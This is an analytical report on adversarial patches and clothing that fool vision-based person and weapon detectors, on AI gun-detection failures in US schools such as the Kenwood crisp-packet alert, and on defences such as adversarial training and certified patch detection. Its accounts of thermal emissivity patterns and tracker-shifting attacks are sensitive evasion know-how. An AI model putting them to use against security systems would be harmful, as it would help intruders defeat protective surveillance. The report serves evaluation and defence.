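TriPatch transferred much better in digital tests. Yan and colleagues computed patches on each of eight detectors and tried them on the other seven, and average precision was below 45% in every pairing. However, their table and text differ on which detector was attacked in each pairing. According to the table's labels, a patch computed on YOLOv2 reduced YOLOv4's average precision to 0.08%, while one computed on YOLOv4 itself left it at 19%. The text's version is more plausible, and it implies that YOLOv2 was easy to fool with any patch and that Faster R-CNN was the hardest to fool, with average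 precision of 28–44%.

Those results are still considerably worse for the detectors than Bagley and colleagues', which suggests that attackers have got better at making patches that work on unfamiliar detectors. The physical test of TriPatch can't confirm this, because the account of it doesn't identify the detector, which may be one the patch was designed to fool.

### Signs in front of real cars

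Cars provide the closest thing to a test on products in everyday use. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and tried to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used three published methods to compute patterns on the object detectors YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The papers that introduced those methods had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors other than those used to compute the patterns.

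Researchers drove at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination of car, sign, method and detector. The patterns failed completely in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which both involved the same car, they hid the stop sign on all three runs.

The results in the original papers poorly predicted which attack would work. One of the two successes used a method with a published transfer rate of only 18.9%. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars tested here, although it had fooled a commercial car in its original paper.

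Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. A pattern that worked half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues also had to recreate the methods from the papers, because none of the original code was public. In tests matching those in the original papers, two of their versions performed about as well as the originals and the third did better, so poor copies probably don't explain the failures.

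Three of the cars stored the signs they detected. When the researchers showed one of these cars a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, the car still responded as if the sign were there. A fake sign therefore has to fool such a car only once, but a pattern that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier hiding attacks on this basis, the success rates of some fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even though the attackers had full access to the model.

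Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory is a major reason why the attacks failed. It can't be the only reason, because the car that failed to detect the stop sign was one of the three that have it, and none of the patterns fooled the car that doesn't. The cars' detectors must also have differed from the ones used to compute the patterns, and probably from each other.

The earlier paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims a more successful attack, in which specially made speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, again without access to its internals. Because the paper covers only one system, its result is compatible with the later ones. An attacker may well find a pattern that works on one product but has little reason to expect it to work on another.

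These studies include no case of anyone using a computed pattern against a deployed sentry. Researchers ran all the tests on cars they were driving or detectors they had set up. No such pattern appears in the published accounts of the Korean crossings either. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack sets off no alarm, and a guard who later watched the recording might notice only a person in a brightly patterned shirt.

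### Hidden in most frames, but still tracked

A sentry's alarm resembles a car's memory of a sign, because an intruder can't undo it by disappearing again. If the T-shirt pattern hides its wearer in 57% of frames and each frame is independent, the chance that it hides him in five frames in a row is

0.57⁵ ≈ 0.06

A system that raises an alarm after a single detection would therefore have a 94% chance of finding him within five frames, or half a second at 10 frames a second. If the tracker instead requires detections in at least three of the five frames, the chance drops to 37% for each set of five, though he may stay in view for many sets.

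As with other misses, though, the results in consecutive frames are far from independent. Suppose he faces the camera half the time, when the pattern hides him in 95% of frames, and is side-on the other half, when it hides him in 19%. The average is still 57%, but the chance of being hidden for five frames in a row is now 77% when he faces the camera and almost zero when he is side-on, or 39% overall.

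In the extreme case, the pattern would hide him in every frame on 57% of visits and in no frame on the rest, so he would escape detection on 57% of visits. A success rate of 57% per frame is consistent with all of these cases.

A tracker can also bridge short gaps in detection. Wang and colleagues note that trackers typically keep an object in memory for at most about three seconds after its last detection, or 30 frames at 10 frames a second. Someone detected before his pattern starts to work can therefore remain briefly on the guard's screen. If the pattern hides him for longer, the tracker drops him, though the alarm may already have sounded.

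Some attacks target the tracker. Most trackers estimate each object's speed, predict its position in the next frame and match new detection boxes to those predictions. A pattern that shifts a box can therefore do more damage than one that removes it.

Suppose a person moves 2 pixels to the right in each frame, and an attack shifts one box another 8 pixels to the right. A tracker that relied entirely on the new box would estimate his speed at 10 pixels per frame. If the detector then missed him for ten frames, the tracker's predicted position would be 88 pixels too far to the right. Real trackers average the speed over several frames, which makes them harder to mislead in this way.

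Besides attacks that swap the identities of two people, Dela Cruz and colleagues describe some that make a tracker drift away from its target or follow objects that don't exist. They give no success rates, so it is hard to judge how serious these attacks are in practice. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking in self-driving vehicles made attacks harder but didn't stop carefully made ones.

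Swapped identities matter more in a building full of people than at an empty fence, where anyone should trigger an alarm. If a system ignores people it has recognised as staff, a swap could give an intruder that status. The system would then raise no alarm, even if the detector had drawn a box around every person.

### Heat instead of colour

A printed pattern relies on differences in colour, and a thermal camera doesn't record colour. The infrared radiation it measures depends on a surface's temperature and on its emissivity. Emissivity is the share of the maximum possible radiation that a surface gives off at its temperature. Ordinary cloth has an emissivity of around 0.95, while bare metal can be below 0.1. An opaque surface reflects whatever share it doesn't emit, so the total leaving it is approximately

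M = ε × σ × T⁴ + (1 − ε) × σ × T_s⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, T the temperature of the surface and T_s the temperature of its surroundings, both in kelvin, and σ is a physical constant. If a jacket is at 30°C and its surroundings are at 10°C, a cloth surface with an emissivity of 0.95 looks about 29°C to a thermal camera, and a metal one with an emissivity of 0.1 looks about 12°C. If the surroundings were also at 30°C, both would look 30°C.

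Attackers can make a pattern for a thermal camera by changing either the temperature or the emissivity of parts of a surface. Published attacks have used small light bulbs, warm and cold stickers, and clothing with patches of insulation. Heating a pattern takes power, and its edges blur as the heat spreads. A pattern made from materials with different emissivities needs no power and keeps sharp edges, but it is fixed.

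Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, tried to overcome the second limitation with a panel whose emissivity changes under a small voltage. They work at China's National University of Defense Technology and present the panel as battlefield camouflage. It has 24 separately controlled cells and can switch between a pattern computed for open country and one for a city. The researchers tested the patterns first as fixed versions made of foil and tape, then on the panel. The table shows attack success rates.

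| Pattern | Indoors | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general | 94% | 82% | 53% |
| Fixed, for open country | 93% | 91% | 31% |
| Fixed, for a city | 94% | 69% | 80% |
| Panel, set for open country | – | 82% | 42% |
| Panel, set for a city | – | 69% | 56% |

How well a pattern worked depended heavily on the background. The fixed pattern for open country was the best there and the worst in the city, where walls and windows fill a thermal picture with warm and cool shapes. An attacker would therefore have to guess what background the camera will see behind him when he reaches the fence.

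The abstract of *AdvDyn* reports success rates of up to 91.55% for switchable patches, but the panel itself never exceeded 82%. It did no better than the general foil pattern in open country and only slightly better in the city. The advantage of switching is that a single panel can show either pattern. The foil versions show how well a closely matched pattern might work, but the panel apparently can't yet reproduce that performance.

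The general foil pattern lost less of its effect with distance than the printed patches did, at least at short range, perhaps because its cells were large. It succeeded in 98% of frames at 2 m and 90% at 8 m. Without a pattern, the detector found 98.7% of people at these distances, so it rarely failed on its own. Chen and colleagues report the same general behaviour for the panel beyond 15 m but give no success rates.

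Changing the detector weakened the attack much more than this change in distance did. In digital tests, the pattern succeeded 81% of the time against YOLOv5, the detector Chen and colleagues used to compute it, but 60% against Faster R-CNN, 50% against DETR and 24% against YOLOv8. A site with a more recent detector would therefore have some protection even without defenses against such attacks.

### Visible light and heat together

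Many night-time systems combine a visible-light camera with a thermal one. A printed shirt may not change the thermal image, because ordinary inks of different colours can have nearly the same emissivity. Foil changes the thermal image but is easy to see in daylight. An attacker who wants to fool both cameras needs one object that works on both, and designing it to fool one limits the options for fooling the other.

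Researchers have nevertheless made patches that do this, and Dela Cruz and colleagues describe newer ones designed to transfer between detectors. The protection a second sensor adds also depends on whether either sensor can trigger the alarm alone or both must detect something.

There is some evidence that patches designed to fool both sensors work less well than those designed to fool one. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier patch of this kind against their thermal YOLOv5 detector, and it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 81% for their own thermal pattern covering the same area of the body. The comparison may be unfair to the older patch, since researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own, and the test measured only how well it fooled the thermal sensor.

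Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that results from visible-light cameras alone can overstate or understate the risk to a system that also uses infrared cameras. They also describe clothing that affects both types of camera, but only when the wearer heats it. Until then it looks ordinary, so a detector could find the wearer normally on every visit before the one when the wearer turns on the heat.

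## Weapon detection in schools

The best-known failures of gun detection in American schools involved no adversarial pattern. One system mistook a crisp packet for a gun, and another mistook a clarinet for one. At a third school, the software was running during a shooting, but the gun never came into view. Schools have the fullest public record of any civilian deployment because state officials, a federal regulator, lawyers and local reporters have all examined what happened.

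### Cameras, gates and Wi-Fi

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, and its competitor ZeroEyes sell software that scans video from a school's existing cameras for guns held in the open. Evolv, a company in Massachusetts, makes walk-through gates. Such gates sense metal with an electromagnetic field and use software trained to tell weapons from phones and water bottles. They can find hidden weapons, but only at the entrance, and staff have to search everyone the gates flag.

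CurvePoint proposes to detect guns using Wi-Fi signals. A body or metal object between a transmitter and a receiver changes the signal's strength and timing, and a trained model can look for changes associated with guns in its training data. In principle, this could reveal a hidden gun without making anyone queue. But walls, furniture and other people also alter the signal, so moving the model to a new building causes a distribution shift. A trial in the Hempfield school district in Pennsylvania could have shown how much this matters, but it went on hold in 2026.

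The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 of the state's school districts. Four used video software and six were considering it, while three used AI gates and none was considering them. Cost probably explains much of the difference in interest. Districts paid about $100,000 for each AI gate and needed at least two staff to run a lane, whereas video software cost $100 to $300 per camera per year. According to the study, no system it covers is fully accurate, so a person has to check every alert.

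### Kenwood, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after football practice. He had been eating a packet of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline of what followed.

Omnilert's system issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's head of school safety, one of its safety managers and a county police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the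 crisp packet.

The detector's error was therefore about two minutes old when people corrected it. The armed response came from what happened 11 minutes after that.

### What the detector responded to

An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen held it, according to The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper. He added that the picture still looks like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has not released the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't check either description.

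Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints. The Baltimore Banner reports that the office found the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet as such. He was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. This is a plausible error for a trained detector. A hand holding a pistol covers much of it, so in training images the shape of the hand may predict a gun almost as well as the visible gun does.

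The first human check also failed, because Omnilert's monitoring team agreed that the image resembled a gun and forwarded it within seconds. The district's staff took one to two minutes and judged it correctly. They also had a short video and the camera's location, which may have helped as much as the extra time. A reviewer who sees only the frame that misled the detector is likely to make the same mistake.

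Allen is Black, and his family believes race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers a moving object and not a person's race or gender. But a detector that doesn't use race as an input can still make more errors on some groups than on others, for example because a dark object stands out less against dark skin. To find out whether this one does, investigators would need to compare false alarms per hour on camera across groups. Testing the software can't answer a separate question from Allen's grandfather, who asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students.

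### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. Under the district's rules, its central safety staff decide whether an alert is valid, and principals receive alerts only to keep them informed. But the principal's phone showed her a possible gunman at her school, and nothing in the message prevented her from acting on it.

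The principal opened the link in the text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation arrived as another text message, and the inspector general concluded that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook it. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds. If the original link had opened on the word "cancelled", she would have had to read it before seeing the picture.

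Sending an alert to more people makes it more likely that somebody will see it, but also that somebody will miss the cancellation. Suppose each of *n* recipients independently has a 5% chance of missing the cancellation. The chance that at least one misses it is

1 − 0.95^n

This is 14% for three recipients and 54% for fifteen. Extra recipients do little to improve the odds that someone sees the original alert in time. If each of three people has a 10% chance of missing it, all three will miss one alert in a thousand. That assumes they miss alerts independently, which is optimistic because all three could be in the same meeting, but the solution to that is a rota rather than a longer list of recipients.

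Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety told The Baltimore Banner that principals are not security experts, and that sending alerts to fewer people prevents miscommunication. Baltimore County's spokesperson pointed out that her district has far more students.

Training was another weak point. Investigators heard that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. The district's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, but later said administrators are expected to deal directly with central security staff. If the district's own office was unsure of the rule two days after the incident, a principal looking at a picture of a possible gun could easily have been unsure too.

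WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports a finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and training school executives and police twice a year. Investigators also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same form. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

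### The students' lawsuit

Allen and his three friends sued on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* lists the defendants as Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal, the head of school safety and police officers. The claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. No court has ruled on any of them.

The complaint alleges that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. If so, the rating didn't equal the chance of being right, because the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts called for contacting the police. The complaint also alleges that at least six police cars arrived, and that officers forced all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* says that police detained all four but searched only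 one. Simpson's (2026) *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* reports that the complaint quotes an officer as saying "It's the Omnilert" after the searches had turned up no weapons.

The most important disagreement is about whether the principal saw the cancellation. The students suing the district allege that she overrode it, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, but the inspector general found that she hadn't seen it. If she hadn't, the district needs a better way of displaying cancellations. If she saw it and disagreed, a better display would not have helped, and the district needs a rule about who makes the final decision.

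The suit also claims that the responding officers had the picture of Allen and didn't look at it before drawing their guns. That would be another missed chance to correct the error, though officers who believe they are approaching an armed person have little time to study a photograph. The police and the school system declined to comment to WMAR-2 News. Omnilert told the station that it was sorry for what the students went through and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

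The students want damages, and they want the court to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols.

### How many alerts are false

Baltimore County's system had sent staff thousands of alerts by late 2025. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that the inspector general found 99% of them to be false positives. The Baltimore Banner reports a weaker finding, that fewer than 1% required contacting the police. An alert may not require the police even when the software correctly detected a gun-shaped object, such as a toy pistol that a security officer deals with by phoning a parent.

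Charles County shows how much the definition of a false positive matters. Its director of school safety says the district has had none, but he also describes alerts about students playing with toy weapons. Under the definition used for fences and borders, those are false alarms because no real weapon was present. But a detector can't reasonably be expected to tell a good replica from a pistol at 20 metres, so a district might sensibly count alerts caused by replicas separately from those caused by crisp packets.

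The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. He gave no source, but the number is consistent with thousands of alerts in about two years. Across the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, it would mean one false alarm per camera every 26 months. That rate is very low for a single camera, but it would still give staff about 4,400 false alarms a year in schools, where guns are rare. The monitoring team has presumably already discarded others.

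Omnilert argues that its system should send anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This is the usual argument for a low threshold, and it works when a false alarm only requires someone to look at a screen. In a school, a false alarm could also get through to armed officers. If one in a thousand did, a system producing 12 false alarms a day would send police to a school for no reason about every 83 days.

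Parkville High, in the same county as Kenwood, had a similar case. Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) describes police responding to an alert at the school and finding no threat.

In the Florida case, ZeroEyes software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun and the middle school went into lockdown, as Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* recounts. ZeroEyes has staff in an operations centre check images before an alert goes out, so someone there must have approved the clarinet image if the company followed its own procedure. The error could spread without anyone at the school misreading a message. At Kenwood, by contrast, the second check worked but its result got lost.

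### Antioch and the cameras that were not looking

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired 10 shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's software was active in the school but raised no alarm before the shooting.

Omnilert and the school district both said that no camera running the software had the gun in view. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, there were cameras at the location, and Omnilert has since recommended turning on gun detection on every eligible camera where feasible. The company and the district both had an interest in this explanation, but news reports agree with it, and it is plausible given how little of a building cameras cover.

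If the explanation is right, the shooting gives no information about how well the detector recognises guns. It does show why that is the wrong number to buy on. The chance of a useful alarm is roughly

V × D × H

where V is the chance that a gun appears in time to a camera running the software, D the chance that the detector then finds it, and H the chance that people pass the alarm on correctly. With invented values of 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95, the result is 45%. A perfect detector would raise it only to 47.5%, while better camera coverage that lifted V to 0.8 would raise it to 72%. At Antioch V was zero.

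Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the shooting, sued Omnilert and the company that installed its system. The school-safety campaigner Max Schachter dates the complaint to 1 May 2026. It alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known that its system had significant limits while advertising "unparalleled reliability" and detection before anyone fires a shot. These allegations, like those in the Kenwood suit, are unproven. They don't depend on the detector having made an error, since a seller could mislead a buyer about coverage even if the detector works perfectly.

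The vendors' other main promise is speed. Undark reports a claim that it takes less than five seconds to go from capturing an image to sending officers. If the Antioch gunman had fired at an even pace, he would have fired about three shots in that time. A careful review like the one at Kenwood would have ended well over a minute after the last shot. Faster review leaves less time to look, and a check that took seconds let the crisp packet alert through. Software can still save valuable time when someone carries a gun openly across a car park or down a long corridor. David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, doubts that notification is the main problem. He said he had never seen a shooting "where there was a lack of notification".

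### Gates that stop thousands of students a day

Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, has about 14,000 entries a day through its gates. About 30% of these, or roughly 4,200, set off an alert. If each search took 30 seconds, staff would spend a total of 35 hours a day searching, nearly all of it in the rush before the first lesson.

Each of these alerts does far less harm than the one at Kenwood, because it leads to a staff member looking in a bag. But thousands of false alerts a day could easily cause the alarm fatigue seen on the Korean border.

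If a gate alerts on 30% of students, the weapons it finds should also be compared with what random searches would find. Without a gate, staff who thoroughly searched 30% of students at random would find about 30% of the weapons coming in. A gate is worth its price only if it finds a much larger share with the same number of searches. A list of confiscated weapons isn't enough to calculate that share, because nobody knows how many weapons the gate missed.

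The New York police tried Evolv scanners in subway stations in the summer of 2024. The department reported that 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. About 4.7% of scans caused an alert, and roughly one alert in eleven was for a knife. These counts don't show whether anyone carried a gun past the scanners, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

The gap between 4.7% in New York and 30% in Baltimore probably has several causes. Students carry laptops and metal water bottles, and operators can choose how sensitive a gate is. The Maryland Center for School Safety notes that how well a gate detects deadly weapons, particularly smaller knives, depends on this setting. An operator can lower the alert rate by accepting more missed weapons, so a low rate doesn't prove that a gate works well.

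In 2022, a student carried a hunting knife through Evolv's scanners at a high school in Utica, New York, and later stabbed a classmate with it, according to the police. Utica replaced the scanners with ordinary metal detectors. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, cited the attack in a case accusing Evolv of deceptive claims about how reliably its scanners detect weapons. A 2024 settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts. The settlement is not a court finding, and one missed knife can't establish how often the scanners miss weapons.

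### Guns found and weapons deterred

The products do find weapons. Undark mentions a student whom police arrested after an Evolv scanner led to a loaded gun. Finding a gun at the door is a success whatever the false-alarm rate. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total combines real and fake ones, so it could represent hundreds of prevented threats or mostly toys. A Baltimore County councilman who had demanded a review of Omnilert said that officials showed him cases in which it helped to prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement that includes his remarks doesn't describe any of them.

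Districts also point to deterrence. Seven in Maryland told the state's researchers that their systems had made schools safer, citing a "huge deterrent effect" and fewer weapons coming in. But schools can count only the weapons they find. If 20 students bring weapons and the system finds half, the count is 10. A later count of 5 could mean that only 10 students now bring one, or that 20 still do and the system finds a quarter. To tell which, schools would also have to test the detector with known items.

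The national research cited in the Maryland study found lower rates of weapon carrying in some cases, but no consistent reduction in threats, fights or victimisation. Much of this research concerns metal detectors and is more than a decade old, so it is only indirect evidence about software on cameras. The study concludes that no definitive research shows that these systems reduce incidents, although districts often report that people feel safer.

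No outside body appears to have checked the vendors' totals of guns found or the claim of a five-second response. The inspector general's work at Kenwood comes closest to an audit, but it covers only one district's alerts and the people who handled them. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has studied visual weapon detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that "we don't know yet" how well they work in real schools.

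## Defences and what they cost

Most published defences are designed to stop patterns computed to fool a detector, but none of the documented failures at borders or in schools involved one. A site owner gets more from a defence that also helps with fog, herons and cardboard boxes. Every defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, needs more computing, causes more false alarms or takes up staff time.

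### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is still learning. It looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change δ to picture *x* that raises the loss L the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the altered picture with its correct label *y*. Adjusting the weights changes which alterations work best, so the software has to keep updating the attack.

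Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In the earlier example, the texture indicates the correct class in 95% of images and the outline does so in 90%. Adversarial training makes the model rely on the outline, because an attacker can change the texture to indicate the wrong class. Accuracy on unaltered images therefore falls from 95% to 90%.

Li and colleagues trained detectors with a version of this method called PBCAT, which adds visible patches and faint noise to the training pictures. Each object has a 50% chance of getting a patch, placed at a random position so that the model can't learn to find objects by finding patches. The software divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 with the largest gradients, where changes affect the loss most. The noise covers the whole picture and changes no pixel value by more than 4/255.

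The noise prepares the detector for patterned clothing, which covers far more of a person than a patch does. Simply doubling the width of the training patches cut average precision against one printed garment from 51% to 25%. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches hide too much of the object for the model to learn from.

The table shows average precision in detecting people with Faster R-CNN. The attacker had full access to each trained model.

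| Training | No attack | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Clothing of Hu and colleagues | Camouflage-style clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT lost only 0.8 points on unaltered photographs. But those photographs are easy, since an ordinary detector already scores 96% on them, and the loss could be larger for small or half-hidden people at a fence. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 for the noise-only method. The finished detector needs no extra computing at the camera.

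An attacker who knows about PBCAT and has a copy of the detector can still degrade its performance considerably, as the table shows. Patterns computed on an ordinary Faster R-CNN are much less effective against it. Two such patches reduced the ordinary detector's average precision to 32% and 54% but left the PBCAT version's at 91% and 86%.

The gains also varied between detectors. With PBCAT, FCOS scored 26% against the camouflage-style clothing, and DN-DETR scored 17% against the clothing of Hu and colleagues. Li and colleagues didn't test any YOLO detector, so buyers whose cameras run YOLO can't tell from these results how well PBCAT would work for them. PBCAT starts from a network that has already been trained adversarially, and none was available for YOLO.

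The clothing results come from a computer-generated person placed in photographs. For a physical check, Li and colleagues ran the detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothes. They report that it found them in most frames but give no rate.

PBCAT may help a little with unfamiliar pictures. On the computer-generated scenes without an attack, it scored 92.5%, compared with 86.4% for the ordinary detector. But the noise-only version scored the same as PBCAT, and both differed from the ordinary detector in other parts of their training, so the patches don't explain the improvement. There is no reason to expect PBCAT to help detect a man under a cardboard box, since the training alterations leave most of each object visible.

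### Finding the patch and painting over it

Before the detector runs, a patch finder searches the picture for a region that resembles an adversarial patch and blacks it out or smooths it, so that the detector can recognise the person from the rest of the picture. Some patch finders are models trained on examples of patches. Others look for typical properties of patches, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or use a model of ordinary images to find regions that don't fit.

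Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared nine such methods on 11 detectors. The table shows six of the methods, with the mean and lowest average precision on people across attacks and detectors.

| Method | What it uses | Average | Lowest | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 31% | – | – |
| NutNet | Model of ordinary images | 77% | 56% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Outlines of suspicious regions | 76% | 41% | 32 s |
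| NAPGuard | Detector trained on patches | 76% | 47% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Abrupt pixel changes | 72% | 30% | 0.83 s |
| SAC | Outlines learned from patches | 61% | 21% | 0.04 s |
| DIFFender | Image generator | 56% | 12% | 12 s |

At 10 frames a second, a defence has 0.1 seconds to process each frame, so only NutNet and SAC of these six would keep up on the hardware used. PAD would process about one frame in 320. Running PAD only on frames that trigger an alarm would save computing, but it would miss an intruder whose patch prevents the alarm.

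PAD also did worse in the physical test, on the 540 photographs of people with printed patches. Many other methods overtook it there because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them, though it did find the real patches. This error is especially serious for a sentry, which has to detect people. If PAD makes the same mistake with someone in ordinary clothes, it will cause the system to miss people even when nobody is attacking it.

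NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but NutNet left attackers with the lowest success rate, so accuracy in locating patches was a poor guide to how well a defence protected the detector. Large patches were easier to find, but the detectors still did worse with them, presumably because blacking out a large patch also removes much of the person.

The methods also helped little against patches designed to look natural, such as a picture of a dog. Two of these were weak attacks that left the detectors with an average precision of 71–73%, but SAC improved on that by less than one point. Zheng and colleagues attribute such failures to training on too narrow a range of patches. Retraining SAC on a wider range raised its score against a design left out of the training data from 4% to 71%. The same retraining raised the score of another method, Adyolo, only from 18% to 22%.

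Attackers who know which patch finder a site uses can design patches to evade it. LGS looks for abrupt changes, so an attacker can compute a smoother patch. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD resisted attacks well. They attribute this to the large, complex model inside it, which makes the gradient hard for an attacker to use. PAD may only seem robust because nobody has yet found a good way to attack it. Jedi looks for regions with unusually dense and irregular detail. An attacker can avoid such detail, but the patch then loses much of its effect on the detector.

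Li and colleagues found worse results when they attacked a range of patch finders with full knowledge of each one. Jedi did best against the patch of Thys and colleagues, with an average precision of 64%, while LGS scored 24%, which was worse than no defence. Every patch finder scored below 5% against the two kinds of clothing.

The two studies suggest how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. Faster R-CNN protected by NAPGuard averaged 86% against Zheng and colleagues' standard attacks but scored 47% against Li and colleagues' patch. The tests also differed in other ways, so not all of that gap comes from the attacker's knowledge.

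Patch finders do not help with fog or an unfamiliar background. They also would not help much with the Marine behind the fir tree, because blacking out the tree would leave little of him to detect.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences come with a proof that attacks within stated limits cannot succeed. PatchGuard and similar defences for classifiers use networks in which each feature depends on a small window of the picture. If a patch is *p* pixels wide, each window is *r* pixels wide and neighbouring windows start *s* pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

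⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction. With an 80-pixel patch, 33-pixel windows and a spacing of 8, that is 14 out of about 80 features across a 640-pixel frame, or roughly 3% of the features in the whole frame. The classifier then limits how much a small group of features can affect the answer, for example by taking a majority vote.

Classifiers that view an image through small windows are worse at recognising ordinary objects. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) puts the loss of accuracy on ImageNet at more than 20% for the best such classifier of the time. The defence it proposes loses less than 1% because it runs such a classifier beside an ordinary detector. If the classifier finds signs of an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system issues an alert. The system will therefore either detect part of any object covered by the proof or issue an alert.

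DetectorGuard also issues false alerts. In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) found that it did so for 5.2% of unaltered everyday photographs from PASCAL-VOC when paired with a detector called YOLOR. At the same rate, a camera running at 10 frames a second would produce about 45,000 false alerts a day before any were grouped together.

ObjectSeeker doesn't need such alerts. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture, blacks out each side of each line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on the 120 resulting pictures. Any line that doesn't cross the patch produces one picture without the patch. If part of the person is still visible in that picture, the detector can find him, and the attacker can't influence the result.

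The software then has to remove duplicate boxes, and an attacker might exploit this step. It discards a box from a masked picture if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box from the full picture, and the attacker can control the full-picture box. But if more than 40% of the discarded box lies on the person, the full-picture box must overlap the person too, so the system still outputs a box that touches him.

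The guarantee applies to a single patch of a stated size and shape. For each object that passes the check, the system will output a box with the right class that covers at least part of the object, whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows. Even a tiny overlap is enough for an alarm. The table shows the share of all objects that passed the check with YOLOR as the detector and a square patch covering 1% of the picture. Without a patch, YOLOR found 80% of the VOC objects and 60% of the COCO objects.

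| Position of the patch | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, COCO | DetectorGuard, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 32.7% | 41.5% | 13.7% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 25.1% | 28.8% | 8.0% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 12.0% | 15.5% | 3.0% |

Of every 100 objects in the VOC image dataset, ObjectSeeker finds 80 when there is no attack. It can guarantee finding 18 against the worst possible patch on the object itself, which is where a worn patch would be. The other 62 may still be found during an attack, but the proof doesn't cover them. Checking whether the guarantee applies requires each object's true location, so the check works on labelled test pictures, but a guard can't use it to learn which live frames are covered.

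ObjectSeeker lowered average precision on ordinary pictures by only about one point, but it runs the detector 121 times per frame. Xiang and colleagues used eight graphics processors and other improvements to cut processing time to 40 milliseconds per frame, or 25 frames a second. At that rate, a site with 100 cameras, each recording 10 frames a second, would need about 320 processors.

Distant people are also a problem. In a frame 1,080 pixels high, the horizontal lines are about 35 pixels apart, so usually only one crosses a person 33 pixels tall. The detector might then have to recognise him from a pair of legs 15 pixels high. More lines would help but would require more computing.

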